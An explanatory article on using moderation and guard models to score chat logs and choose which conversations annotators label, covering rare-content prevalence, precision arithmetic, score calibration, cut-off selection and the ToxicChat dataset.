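# Using moderation models to choose which conversations people label

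## Why rare content has to be searched for before it is labelled

Pre-screening means using a model to score unlabelled text and decide which items people will label. The model is usually a moderation model, which takes a message or a conversation and returns a score, normally between 0 and 1, for each of several kinds of unwanted content, such as hate, threats or self-harm. The people, called annotators, read each item and record whether it breaks a written policy that defines what counts as a violation. A model can easily score millions of messages, while a team of annotators may get through only a few thousand in a round, so the choice of which messages to give them matters a great deal.

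Chatbot developers pre-screen their own traffic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation model partly by using the latest version to score random production data before annotators saw any of it. Social and gaming platforms have the same problem with posts and chat. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abuse detection, calls labelling a historic bottleneck because human moderators cannot produce training data as fast as new slang and coded hate speech appear.

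Researchers who study chat logs often start from scores that somebody else computed. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of one million conversations from two sites where people try out chatbots, includes the output of an OpenAI moderation model for every message. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) uses those outputs for the 777,453 conversations tagged as English. Without scores of some kind, a log this large is nearly impossible to read through. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, 2026) collected about two million messages from four Roblox games and found it prohibitively expensive to analyse them by hand.

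People can use the labels to train a classifier, test one, or measure how common something is. A training set mainly needs enough examples of the target content, and it does little harm if they are far more common there than in real traffic. A test set can deliberately favour hard cases. OpenAI did this in an addendum to the safety documentation for its GPT-5 model, building tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. To measure how common self-harm is in a log, however, people cannot rely only on a batch chosen to contain a lot of it.

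### How rare the content is

An item is a positive if it belongs to the category sought and a negative otherwise. Prevalence is the share of all items that are positives.

In a sample of prompts that users had sent to OpenAI's models, Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. At those rates, annotators labelling random prompts would have to go through about 250,000 to find 100 examples of self-harm and about 590,000 to find 100 of hateful threats. Assuming thirty seconds per label, which is quick for long prompts, finding the self-harm examples alone would take about 2,100 hours, roughly a year of one person's work.

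In a later experiment in the same paper, the team labelled randomly drawn prompts to compare them with prompts chosen by a model. Of the random prompts, 0.09% involved self-harm and 0.03% hateful threats, about double the paper's first pair of figures. The traffic may have changed between the two samples, but chance could also explain the gap. The experiment drew about 2,000 prompts in each of three rounds, so if the percentages cover all three, they come from about five self-harm prompts and two hateful threats, too few to estimate the rates precisely. Even at the higher rates, finding 100 positives would take about 110,000 random labels for self-harm and 330,000 for hateful threats.

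Chatbot developers have since published rates for other kinds of sensitive conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimated rates for conversations that show signs of suicidal thinking or intent, signs of psychosis or mania, or heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot, examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that an exchange could lead someone towards false beliefs, values they do not really hold, or actions at odds with their values. After a filter removed purely technical chats, a version of Claude rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe", and the company validated the ratings against human labels. The model also rated users' vulnerability on the same scale, with acute crisis at the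 severe end.

| Source | Unit | Category | Prevalence | Random labels for 100 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov and colleagues | prompt | self-harm | 0.04% | 250,000 |
| Markov and colleagues | prompt | hateful threats | 0.017% | 590,000 |
| OpenAI | message | suicidal ideation or intent | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| OpenAI | message | possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |
| OpenAI | message | emotional attachment | 0.03% | 330,000 |
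| Anthropic | conversation | severe potential for distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 130,000 |
| Anthropic | conversation | severe potential for distorted values | 1 in 2,100 | 210,000 |
| Anthropic | conversation | severe potential for distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | 600,000 |
| Anthropic | conversation | severe user vulnerability | about 1 in 300 | 30,000 |

The 0.04% and 0.05% figures measure different things, so their similarity is not evidence that talk of self-harm has held steady for years. Markov and colleagues counted text that graphically describes self-harm or shows support for it, regardless of who wrote it or why, while the 2025 estimate counts explicit or implicit signs that a user is thinking of suicide. The traffic also differed, because the earlier prompts predate ChatGPT and were often long texts with worked examples for the model to imitate.

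The rate also depends on whether people or messages are counted. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is three times the share for messages, even though the definition for users is narrower, because one person sends many messages and a single one is enough to count that person. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly, and that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. Newer estimates may appear in the Community Safety Report that OpenAI plans for 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

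Some unwanted content is less scarce. In the random prompts that Markov and colleagues labelled, 1.49% were sexual and 3.4% fell into at least one unwanted category. A team that wanted 100 sexual prompts could get them by labelling about 6,700 random prompts, and could reasonably skip pre-screening. Anthropic's mild cases, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations, are also common enough to find this way. Searching is needed for the severe categories, where a missed case also does the most damage.

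The share of items a model flags differs from prevalence, although the two often appear side by side. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations with five chatbots, one detector flagged toxic user content in 6.8% of conversations and another in 9.7%. Nobody can tell from these figures alone how many of the flags were right.

The gap between detectors can be much wider. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) compared three moderation models on the same 258 therapy dialogues. Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1% of the material, OpenAI's model 2%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 28%. About nine in ten of Llama Guard's flags came from a category for specialised financial, medical or legal advice, which therapists routinely give. Without that category, its share would fall to around 3%, close to the other two. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences in which harms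 the models cover, and little came from how well they detect them.

### What a moderation model does to the odds

An invented example shows how much pre-screening can help. Suppose a log holds 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are positives, a prevalence of 0.1%. A moderation model scores every message, and the team picks a cut-off, the score at which it starts to treat an item differently. Here the model flags whatever scores at or above the cut-off, with these results:

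| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Negatives | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| All messages | 20,780 | 979,220 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of all positives that the model flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, 19,980 of 999,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are positives, 800 of 20,780, or 3.85%. All three would change if the team moved the cut-off.

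A precision under 4% would be a failure in a system that blocked messages automatically. It is this low because harmful messages are rare in the log, so the 2% of harmless messages that are wrongly flagged far outnumber the 80% of harmful messages that are caught. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

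For choosing what to label, though, 3.85% should be compared with the rate under random selection, which is about 38 times lower. An annotator would find one positive in every 26 randomly selected flagged messages, compared with one in every 1,000 messages selected at random from all traffic. Collecting 100 positives would therefore take about 2,600 labels with flagging and 100,000 without it.

In general, with prevalence $p$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

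$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is both positive and flagged, and the denominator is the share that is flagged. Dividing precision by prevalence gives the gain over random labelling, which equals recall divided by the flagged share. In the example, this is 0.80 / 0.02078, or about 38. When positives are rare, nearly everything the model flags is a false positive, so lowering the false positive rate can increase the gain more than raising recall can. Perfect recall would increase it only to about 48, while halving the false positive rate to 1% would increase it to about 74.

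At the 0.04% rate that Markov and colleagues reported for self-harm, the same imaginary model's precision would drop to about 1.6%, and finding 100 positives would take about 6,300 labels instead of 250,000. At the 0.017% rate for hateful threats, precision would be about 0.7%, and 100 positives would take about 14,800 labels instead of 590,000. That is still a lot of labelling, but a team can pay for it. The gains that Markov and colleagues measured were smaller. Their batches, which mixed high-scoring prompts with random and uncertain ones, contained positives at 10 to 22 times the random rate, depending on the category.

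### The cycle, and the trouble with it

In practice, a team works in repeated rounds in which the current model helps choose what people label next. This is called active learning. In each round, the team draws a large pool of unlabelled items from its logs and scores them all. It discards most of the low-scoring items, at least for that round, and chooses a batch from the rest, usually considering variety as well as score. Annotators label the batch, and the team retrains the model on the enlarged set of labels. The team then measures how well the new model performs and, optionally, how common the content is, before using the new model to score a fresh pool.

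The main difficulty is that the model being improved also determines what people see. In the invented log, 200 positives scored below the cut-off and 800 scored above it. Missing the 200 matters more if they have something in common, as missed items often do. If they were a random assortment much like the 800, a model retrained on the 800 would probably pick up many of them. Markov and colleagues found that their model was weak on typographical errors and on deliberate disguises, such as an insult with a space between each letter. Such a message gets a low score and never reaches an annotator, so the next model has no example to learn from and gives it a low score again.

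Kaushik came across the results of such gaps on Roblox. Numerous messages involving grooming, bullying and self-harm had passed through the platform's automated moderation, and users whose messages it had already flagged went on sending harmful ones with a range of evasion techniques. A team that built its next training set only from what that system caught would have been short of precisely these messages. Researchers who rely on ready-made scores inherit the problem. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, the argument for the moderation outputs in LMSYS-Chat-1M is that one classifier scored everything, which makes comparisons between chatbots fairer. It also means that a form of abuse the classifier overlooks goes missing for every chatbot at once. (That study has a word list for hostility aimed at the chatbot as well, which gives it a second way in.)

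Labelling only the flagged messages will not reveal a gap like this. If the team in the example labelled all 20,780 of them, it would find 800 positives, all flagged by the model, and recall would appear to be 100%. Labelling some unflagged messages could reveal the 200 missed positives, but they are spread among 979,220 messages, or about one in 4,900. That is nearly five times as rare as positives were in the original log, and a random sample of 2,000 unflagged messages would probably contain none.

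## Scoring the conversations with a moderation model

A message's score determines whether an annotator sees it. Moderation models compute this score in different ways, and the method affects how finely a team can rank its messages and whether the team can read a score as a probability.

### Three ways to produce a score

In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI built a classifier that scores text in eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and the most severe forms of the first three. A GPT model condenses the text into a list of numbers. Eight small output networks each use that list to compute a score between 0 and 1 for one category. The scores need not add up to 1, so a threat against a religious group can score high on both hate and violence. The GPT model processes the text only once for all eight scores, which saves compute. Adding a ninth category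 requires collecting labels for it and training again.

Guard models are built from large language models, which assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The prompt contains a description of the harm, the text to judge and a question. The score comes from the probability of the answer. Google's ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the text violates a stated principle. Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token and, if the text is unsafe, lists the violated categories on the next line.

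Language models usually report log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. The ShieldGemma Team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, gives this formula for turning two of them into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}/T} + \alpha}{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}/T} + e^{\ell_{\text{No}}/T} + 2\alpha}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{Yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{No}}$ are the log-probabilities of the two answers, and increasing the settings $T$ or $\alpha$ moves scores towards 0.5. Google's team used $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, so the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

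Suppose the log-probability is −1.2 for "Yes" and −0.4 for "No". Raising $e$ to those powers gives probabilities of 0.301 and 0.670. They add up to 0.971 because the model assigned the remaining 3% to other tokens, such as "yes" in lower case. The score is 0.301 / 0.971, or 0.31. With $T = 2$ it would be 0.40.

Some software returns only the log-probability of the token the model wrote. *TWGuard* (2026) describes recovering a score from Llama Guard in this case by exponentiating the log-probability. A log-probability of −0.22 corresponds to a probability of 0.80, so the score is 0.80 if the token was "unsafe" and about 0.20 if it was "safe".

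A team should also check which harms a score covers. ShieldGemma scores one harm at a time, so six harms take six runs. Llama Guard can check its whole list of harms in one run, but the score taken from its first token then reflects the chance of any violation. Ranking therapy dialogues by that score would be a poor way to find self-harm, because most of Llama Guard 3's flags on them were for specialised advice. Inan and colleagues get a score for a single category by leaving only that category in the prompt.

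The remaining option is to give a general language model a written policy in its prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta does this. The prompt combines an instruction, the policy and the content. The model reasons through the policy step by step and then writes a label, and the probability of the label's token is the score.

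The reasoning causes a problem because the conclusion usually appears in it before the model outputs the label. The label is then nearly certain, and scores cluster at 0 and 1. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) showed this by interrupting a model after each token of its reasoning and recording the score. For one harmless text, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning, which led to the wrong label. Reasoning again from scratch seldom changes the verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that a new round of reasoning changed 2.5% of a reasoning guard's verdicts on text and 7.8% on images.

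Reasoning generally made the models that Chegini and colleagues tested more accurate overall, but worse at detecting unsafe texts when few false positives were allowed. At a false positive rate of 1%, a model trained for safety classification found 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first. At those rates, in a log where 0.1% of messages are positives, annotators would find one positive in every 26 flagged messages if the model answered directly and one in every 73 if it reasoned first.

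Liu, Lu and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to run the reasoning several times and average the scores, which helped slightly but levelled off after about four runs. The other was to have the model make a first decision, answer specific sub-questions about the evidence, and then decide again. This second remedy raised recall from 5% to 59% with the cut-off set for 90% precision, but the result comes from a single internal task at Meta.

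Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 works worse than reading token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues compared the two on QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, with its reasoning switched off. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall was 30.6% with token probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence. They suspect the model uses too few distinct numbers to allow a precise cut-off.

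### Graded scores and bare verdicts

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) lists what a range of guard models return, and *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) does the same for four systems.

| System | Normal output | Route to a graded score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | score for each category | already graded |
| ShieldGemma | score for one stated policy | already graded |
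| Shieldstral | score for one yes/no question | already graded |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | "safe" or "unsafe", with categories | probability of the first token |
| WildGuard | yes or no for harmful request, harmful reply and refusal | probability of each answer |
| Qwen3Guard | safe, controversial or unsafe | probability of the label |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | reasoning, then a label | probability of the label, probably bunched at 0 and 1 |

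A verdict without a score is much less useful for choosing what to label. Suppose a model flags 20,780 messages and the team can label 2,000. With verdicts alone, it can only pick among the flagged messages at random. It cannot take the most suspicious ones first, look just below the cut-off for near misses, or use uncertainty sampling, which picks the items the model is least sure about (with two classes, those scored nearest 0.5). Teams that run an open model themselves can get scores from the token probabilities, but this isn't possible with a hosted service that hides them.

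### Whether a score of 0.7 means 70%

A model is calibrated if each score matches the fraction of items with that score that are positives, so that 70% of the items it scores at 0.7 are positives. An uncalibrated model can still rank items perfectly, for example by giving every positive 0.2 and every negative 0.1. But a team needs calibrated scores to predict how many positives a batch will contain, or to know which items are about equally likely to be positive or negative.

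To check calibration, the team divides its scored messages into bands, such as 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8, labels a random sample from each band, and compares the share of positives with the band's average score. About 100 labels per band give a rough estimate. If 70 are positive, the true share probably lies between 61% and 79%.

Researchers often condense such a check into one number, the expected calibration error. They group $N$ items into bands $B_m$ by the model's confidence in its own verdict, and average the gap between accuracy and confidence:

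$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration error of nine guard models on public benchmarks. The lowest average error was 14.4% for users' prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for chatbots' replies, from MD-Judge. Most of the models were overconfident, and their errors varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's error was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another.

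More recent models have the same weakness. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts wrong verdicts made with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard separated safe from unsafe text well but had a high rate of these errors. They are particularly harmful in pre-screening, because a positive that the model confidently calls safe is ranked at the very bottom.

For rare content, the calibration error can also be low even when the scores of flagged messages are badly wrong. In the invented log from the previous section, the model flagged 20,780 of 1,000,000 messages, and 3.85% of those were positives. If the flagged messages had an average score of 0.8, their scores would be far too high. But they make up only about 2% of the log, so they would add just 1.6 percentage points to the calibration error.

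The share of positives in the data also affects how to interpret a score. Suppose a model is calibrated on a benchmark where half the items are positives, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 7 to 3. If the team applies it to traffic where one message in 1,000 is a positive, and the two classes otherwise look the same, the odds shrink by a factor of 999. Only about 0.2% of the messages scored at 0.7 would be positives. Messages scored at 0.5 would contain no more positives than a random sample, and a message would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being one. Uncertainty sampling on the raw scores would therefore pick the wrong messages.

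Teams can correct scores with a formula fitted on labelled data:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here $p$ is the old score and $p'$ is the new one. Temperature scaling, a common method, fits only $a$ and fixes $b$ at zero. It can reduce overconfidence, but a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and the messages nearest to it remain the nearest. Correcting the benchmark example requires changing $b$ instead, to about −6.9. A team should fit both numbers using labels from its own traffic. If it labelled some bands more heavily than others, it has to weight the labels to match the full log.

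A temperature fitted on one dataset may help little on others. When Liu, Huang and colleagues fitted it on one small dataset and applied it to the others, WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's average error on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It measures a model's bias toward each answer by giving it a blank text. It then divides each answer's probability by that answer's probability for the blank text, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank prompt a 90.5% chance of being safe, so the method would raise an "unsafe" score of 0.30 to 0.80. Contextual calibration lowered the average error on prompts for most of the models but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%. It is worth trying when a team has no labels, as long as the team checks the result as soon as it has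 some.

### Preparing the text

Chat logs contain names, addresses and phone numbers, which neither annotators nor an outside scoring service should see without good reason. Markov and colleagues masked personal data before their model scored the text. Replacing a detail with a marker for its type, such as "phone number", is better than deleting it, because its presence may be evidence. Roblox treats requests for personal information as a possible first step towards more severe issues, and a team looking for grooming would want to know that one user had asked for another's number.

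Logs also contain many exact duplicates, such as greetings and prompts sent by scripts. A team can score each distinct text once and store how often it occurred, since it will need the counts to estimate rates. It is better to score near-duplicates separately. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guard models' scores shift between paraphrases, more so in smaller models, so a reworded threat may score quite differently from the original. The ShieldGemma Team reduced the number of near-duplicates later, when choosing what to send to annotators.

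The team then decides whether to score single messages, messages paired with their replies, or whole conversations. Scoring single messages takes little compute and shows exactly which message is the problem, but it misses harm that depends on context, since "Do it tonight" could be about homework or suicide. Scoring a message with its reply helps find cases where the chatbot responded badly. Some patterns, such as grooming or a slowly worsening crisis, may appear only in a whole conversation.

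However, a guard model may not judge the reply separately from the user's message. Liu, Huang and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every reply with a single space, and asked Llama Guard models to judge only the reply. A blank reply is harmless, but Llama Guard 3 gave it an average 62.9% chance of being safe after a safe prompt and only 16.4% after an unsafe one. A team that used such scores to find harmful replies would collect many harmless replies to unsafe prompts.

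Long conversations are also harder to score. Meta trained the original Llama Guard on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, and Google trained ShieldGemma on up to about 8,000, including the instructions and the policy. Software may cut off anything beyond a set limit without warning. If it keeps only the first 8,000 tokens of a 12,000-token conversation, the score doesn't reflect the last third, where a user may mention suicide. Even when the model processes the full text, one alarming sentence may barely change the score of a long, otherwise ordinary chat.

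The usual solution is to split the conversation into overlapping windows, score each, and keep the highest score. This makes long conversations more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 20 windows has an 18% chance of being flagged. So the team should store the number of windows along with the score and compare conversations of similar length.

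### How current models do on real traffic

Developers mostly report results on benchmarks, often as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. Calvi and colleagues report an average F1 of 84.9% on text benchmarks for both Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is nearly seven times as large. Many of these benchmarks contain a far higher share of harmful text than real traffic does, which makes high precision much easier to reach.

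In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested current models on 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. Human reviewers judged 2.7% of the posts unsafe. The models received Bluesky's policy except where the table notes otherwise. The last column is precision divided by the 2.7% unsafe rate.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Gain over random labelling |
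|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 20 times |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 16 times |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 11 times |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 11 times |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 6 times |
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 3 times |
| Shieldstral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 3 times |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 37 times |

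The general models did better than the specialised guards. Llama Guard 4 scored well below Llama 4, the general model it derives from, even with the same policy. Shieldstral found nearly every unsafe post, but it flagged a third of all posts. Its cut-off was 0.5, and a higher one might suit this traffic better. Compared with bare category descriptions, detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%.

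These results come from only about 27 unsafe posts, so small differences between models mean little. Many posts also include images, and Llama Guard is designed for conversations with chatbots, where it may do better. There is less evidence from real chat logs. Chegini and colleagues report that QwQ-32B found 46.8% of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 1% on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real prompts to a chatbot.

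*Beyond Simulations* (2026) covers 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot. A safety classifier and a model acting as judge both screened the conversations. Clinicians then reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing either model's output, looking for users at risk of suicide or self-injury who got no crisis resources from the classifier or the chatbot. The review put the upper limit for such cases at 0.5% of all conversations. This suggests that these failures are not frequent, but there could still be as many as 100 in the full log.

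A team choosing a model should compare a few candidates, including a general model with the team's policy in its prompt, on several hundred labelled items from the team's own log.

### Running a cheap model first

The better models cost more. With the most detailed policy, Majumdar and colleagues paid up to 49 dollars to run Gemini 3.5 on 4,000 posts and up to 63 dollars for GPT-5.6. At that Gemini rate, about 1.2 cents per item, scoring a million messages would cost 12,250 dollars. Short messages without images should cost less, and long conversations more.

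A small classifier could score everything first, at an assumed 1/150 of Gemini's price. That assumption borrows a speed ratio from Na, who found that a guard answering in a single pass was about 150 times faster than one that reasons. The small model would cost 82 dollars for the million messages. If it sent Gemini only the 20,780 messages flagged in the invented log, Gemini would cost another 255 dollars. The total would be about 337 dollars, roughly 1/36 of the cost of running Gemini on everything.

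Filtering with the small model first saves money but loses 200 of the 1,000 positives, which never reach Gemini. The second stage is fairly cheap, so the team can lower the first cut-off. Passing on 100,000 messages should recover some of the missed positives and would bring the total to about 1,300 dollars, still roughly a ninth of the full cost. Annotators would need 173 hours to read the original 20,780 messages at thirty seconds each, so paying a better model to rank them first is well worthwhile.

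Using the second model to rank messages is safer than using it to discard them. If Gemini's recall were 67%, as on Bluesky, and the two models' misses were unrelated, discarding every message Gemini classified as safe would leave only about 54% of the original positives after both stages.

Some systems pass on only the items the first model is unsure about. *SafeLens* (2026) does this for video, using a fast model that passes difficult cases to a slower one. The approach depends on the first model's confidence being well calibrated. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a poorly calibrated guard model that looked accurate only because it decided a small set of easy cases and deferred the rest. For rare content, confident mistakes are the greater danger because they never reach the second model.

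At the largest scale, the first model has to be small. Roblox reported an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day in early 2025, which would cost about 75 million dollars a day at 1.2 cents each. Its filters are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, and they store their numbers at lower precision to run faster.

### Recording which model produced a score

For years, researchers relied on Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity. Google updated the model behind it without version numbers, so the same comment could get different scores at different times, and researchers could not tell from a stored score which model had produced it. A rise in average toxicity scores between two years might therefore come from a change in what users wrote or from a model update.

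Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will not offer direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score new text or check old results.

Teams that still depend on Perspective should use the remaining weeks to score a fixed set of labelled messages with both Perspective and its replacement, then use the labels to choose a new cut-off. They shouldn't reuse the old cut-off, because the same score can mean different things in different models. Chance and Chang, for instance, used a cut-off of 0.7 for Perspective and 0.5 for ShieldGemma.

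The same risk exists with any hosted model. Chance and Chang used OpenAI's moderation model under the name "omni-moderation-latest", which may point to a different model next year. A team should store each score with the date, the exact model version if the service gives one, the prompt and policy, the unit of text, and any length limit. With an open model, the team can also keep a copy of the model and use it to rescore old messages.

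## Setting the score below which nothing is labelled

Once every message has a score, the team has to choose a cut-off, and annotators never see messages that score below it. A low cut-off discards only messages with scores near zero, nearly all of which are negatives, but it leaves annotators with a large set in which positives are rare. A high cut-off keeps only likely positives, so annotators find them quickly, but they may never see most of the positives in the log.

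### Two more cut-offs on the same log

In the invented log of 1,000,000 messages with 1,000 positives, the model had 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate. Suppose the same model has 98% recall and a 40% false positive rate at a lower cut-off, and 30% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate at a higher one. The labelling hours assume thirty seconds per label.

| | Low cut-off | Middle cut-off | High cut-off |
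|---|---|---|---|
| Messages kept | 400,580 | 20,780 | 1,299 |
| Positives kept | 980 | 800 | 300 |
| Positives missed | 20 | 200 | 700 |
| Precision | 0.24% | 3.85% | 23% |
| Labels per positive found | 409 | 26 | 4.3 |
| Hours to label everything kept | 3,338 | 173 | 11 |

With the high cut-off, a team needs only about 430 labels to find 100 positives. But it can never find more than 300, and those are the positives the model already detects most easily.

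As the cut-off falls, each extra positive soon takes far more labels to find. Going from the high cut-off to the middle one adds 19,481 messages and 500 positives, or 39 labels per extra positive. Going from the middle to the low one adds 379,800 messages and only 180 positives, or 2,110 labels per extra positive. Labelling at random from the whole log would take only 1,000 on average, since one message in 1,000 is a positive. A team should therefore use a low cut-off only to shrink the pool, here by 60% with the loss of 20 positives, before choosing a batch to label from the rest.

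Real models show the same trade-off. *ExpGuard* (2026) tests guard models on prompts from specialised fields. Allowing a false positive rate of 5% instead of 1% raised the average recall of one model, Aegis-Guard-D, from 43.5% to 75.4% on prompts. In the invented log, the 1% rate would mean labelling about 10,400 messages to find 435 positives, and the 5% rate would mean labelling about 50,700 to find 754. Each of the 319 extra positives would require about 126 more labels.

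Some systems use two cut-offs. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) analyses a design in which the software rejects everything below the lower cut-off and accepts everything above the upper one, and people judge the rest. Raising the lower cut-off reduces the reviewers' workload but misses more positives. Accepting high scores automatically is a bad idea when the aim is to collect labels for rare content. Even above the high cut-off in the example, 77% of the messages are negatives, and the team would train its next model on them as positives.

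### How the ToxicChat study chose its cut-off

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a low cut-off to build a dataset of about 10,000 user prompts from a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. They took a random sample of opening prompts from two weeks in spring 2023, removed very short and non-English ones, and masked personal details. Four of the researchers then labelled the same 720 prompts as a trial. They agreed 96% of the time and judged 7.22% of the prompts toxic.

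The team tested existing tools on the finished dataset, running OpenAI's and Perspective's tools at their recommended settings. It also trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on half the dataset and tested it on the other half. The last column covers "jailbreaking" prompts, which are meant to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules and often look harmless.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Recall on jailbreaking prompts |
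|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Perspective, cut-off 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

Labelling only the prompts that Perspective flagged at 0.7 would have missed 97% of the toxic ones, but in the trial toxicity still rose with the score. No cut-off cleanly separated toxic prompts from harmless ones. The lowest-scoring prompts were nearly all harmless, though, so the researchers used a moderation tool only to rule prompts out.

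To find a cut-off, they grouped the trial prompts into bands by score and asked how many they could leave unlabelled if they tolerated a given error rate in each band. With a 1% tolerance, they could leave 61% of the prompts unlabelled using Perspective but only 40% using OpenAI's model. With a 10% tolerance, OpenAI's model did better, at 91% to Perspective's 78%. Perspective had much lower recall than OpenAI's model at the recommended settings, yet it was better for discarding prompts at the strictest tolerance. A team should therefore compare models at the low scores where it plans to use them.

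The researchers chose Perspective and the 1% tolerance, which put the cut-off at $10^{-1.43}$, or about 0.037. Of the first 7,599 prompts, 4,668 scored below it, and the researchers recorded those as non-toxic without reading them. Two annotators read each of the other 2,931 and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers later labelled another 2,756 prompts by hand. After some removals, the dataset had 10,166 prompts, of which people had labelled 5,634.

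### How much one miss in 48 proves

In the trial, the chosen cut-off would have missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts, about 2%, which Lin and colleagues considered acceptable. But 48 is a small number. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the miss rate $p$ at which a sample of 48 would contain no more than one miss only 2.5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{48} + 48p(1-p)^{47} = 0.025$$

The solution is about 11%. A similar calculation puts the lower end at 0.05%. So the cut-off might have lost almost none of the toxic prompts or as many as one in nine. (A toxicity rate of 7.22% among 720 prompts implies 52 toxic ones, and the researchers do not explain why they counted 48. With 52, the upper end would still be about 10%.)

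The estimate is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the cut-off on the same 720 prompts. In a theoretical paper on filters of this kind, *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) insist that labels used to choose a cut-off cannot also certify it. The later 2,756 prompts could have provided a fresh test if nobody had filtered them first. At the same toxicity rate, they would contain about 200 toxic prompts, and the team could have counted how many of those scored below 0.037.

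The 1% tolerance worked because toxic prompts were fairly common. In a log where 0.1% of messages are positive, a team could discard every message and still be wrong about only 0.1% of them. For rare content, the team has to limit the share of positives it loses, for example to 5%.

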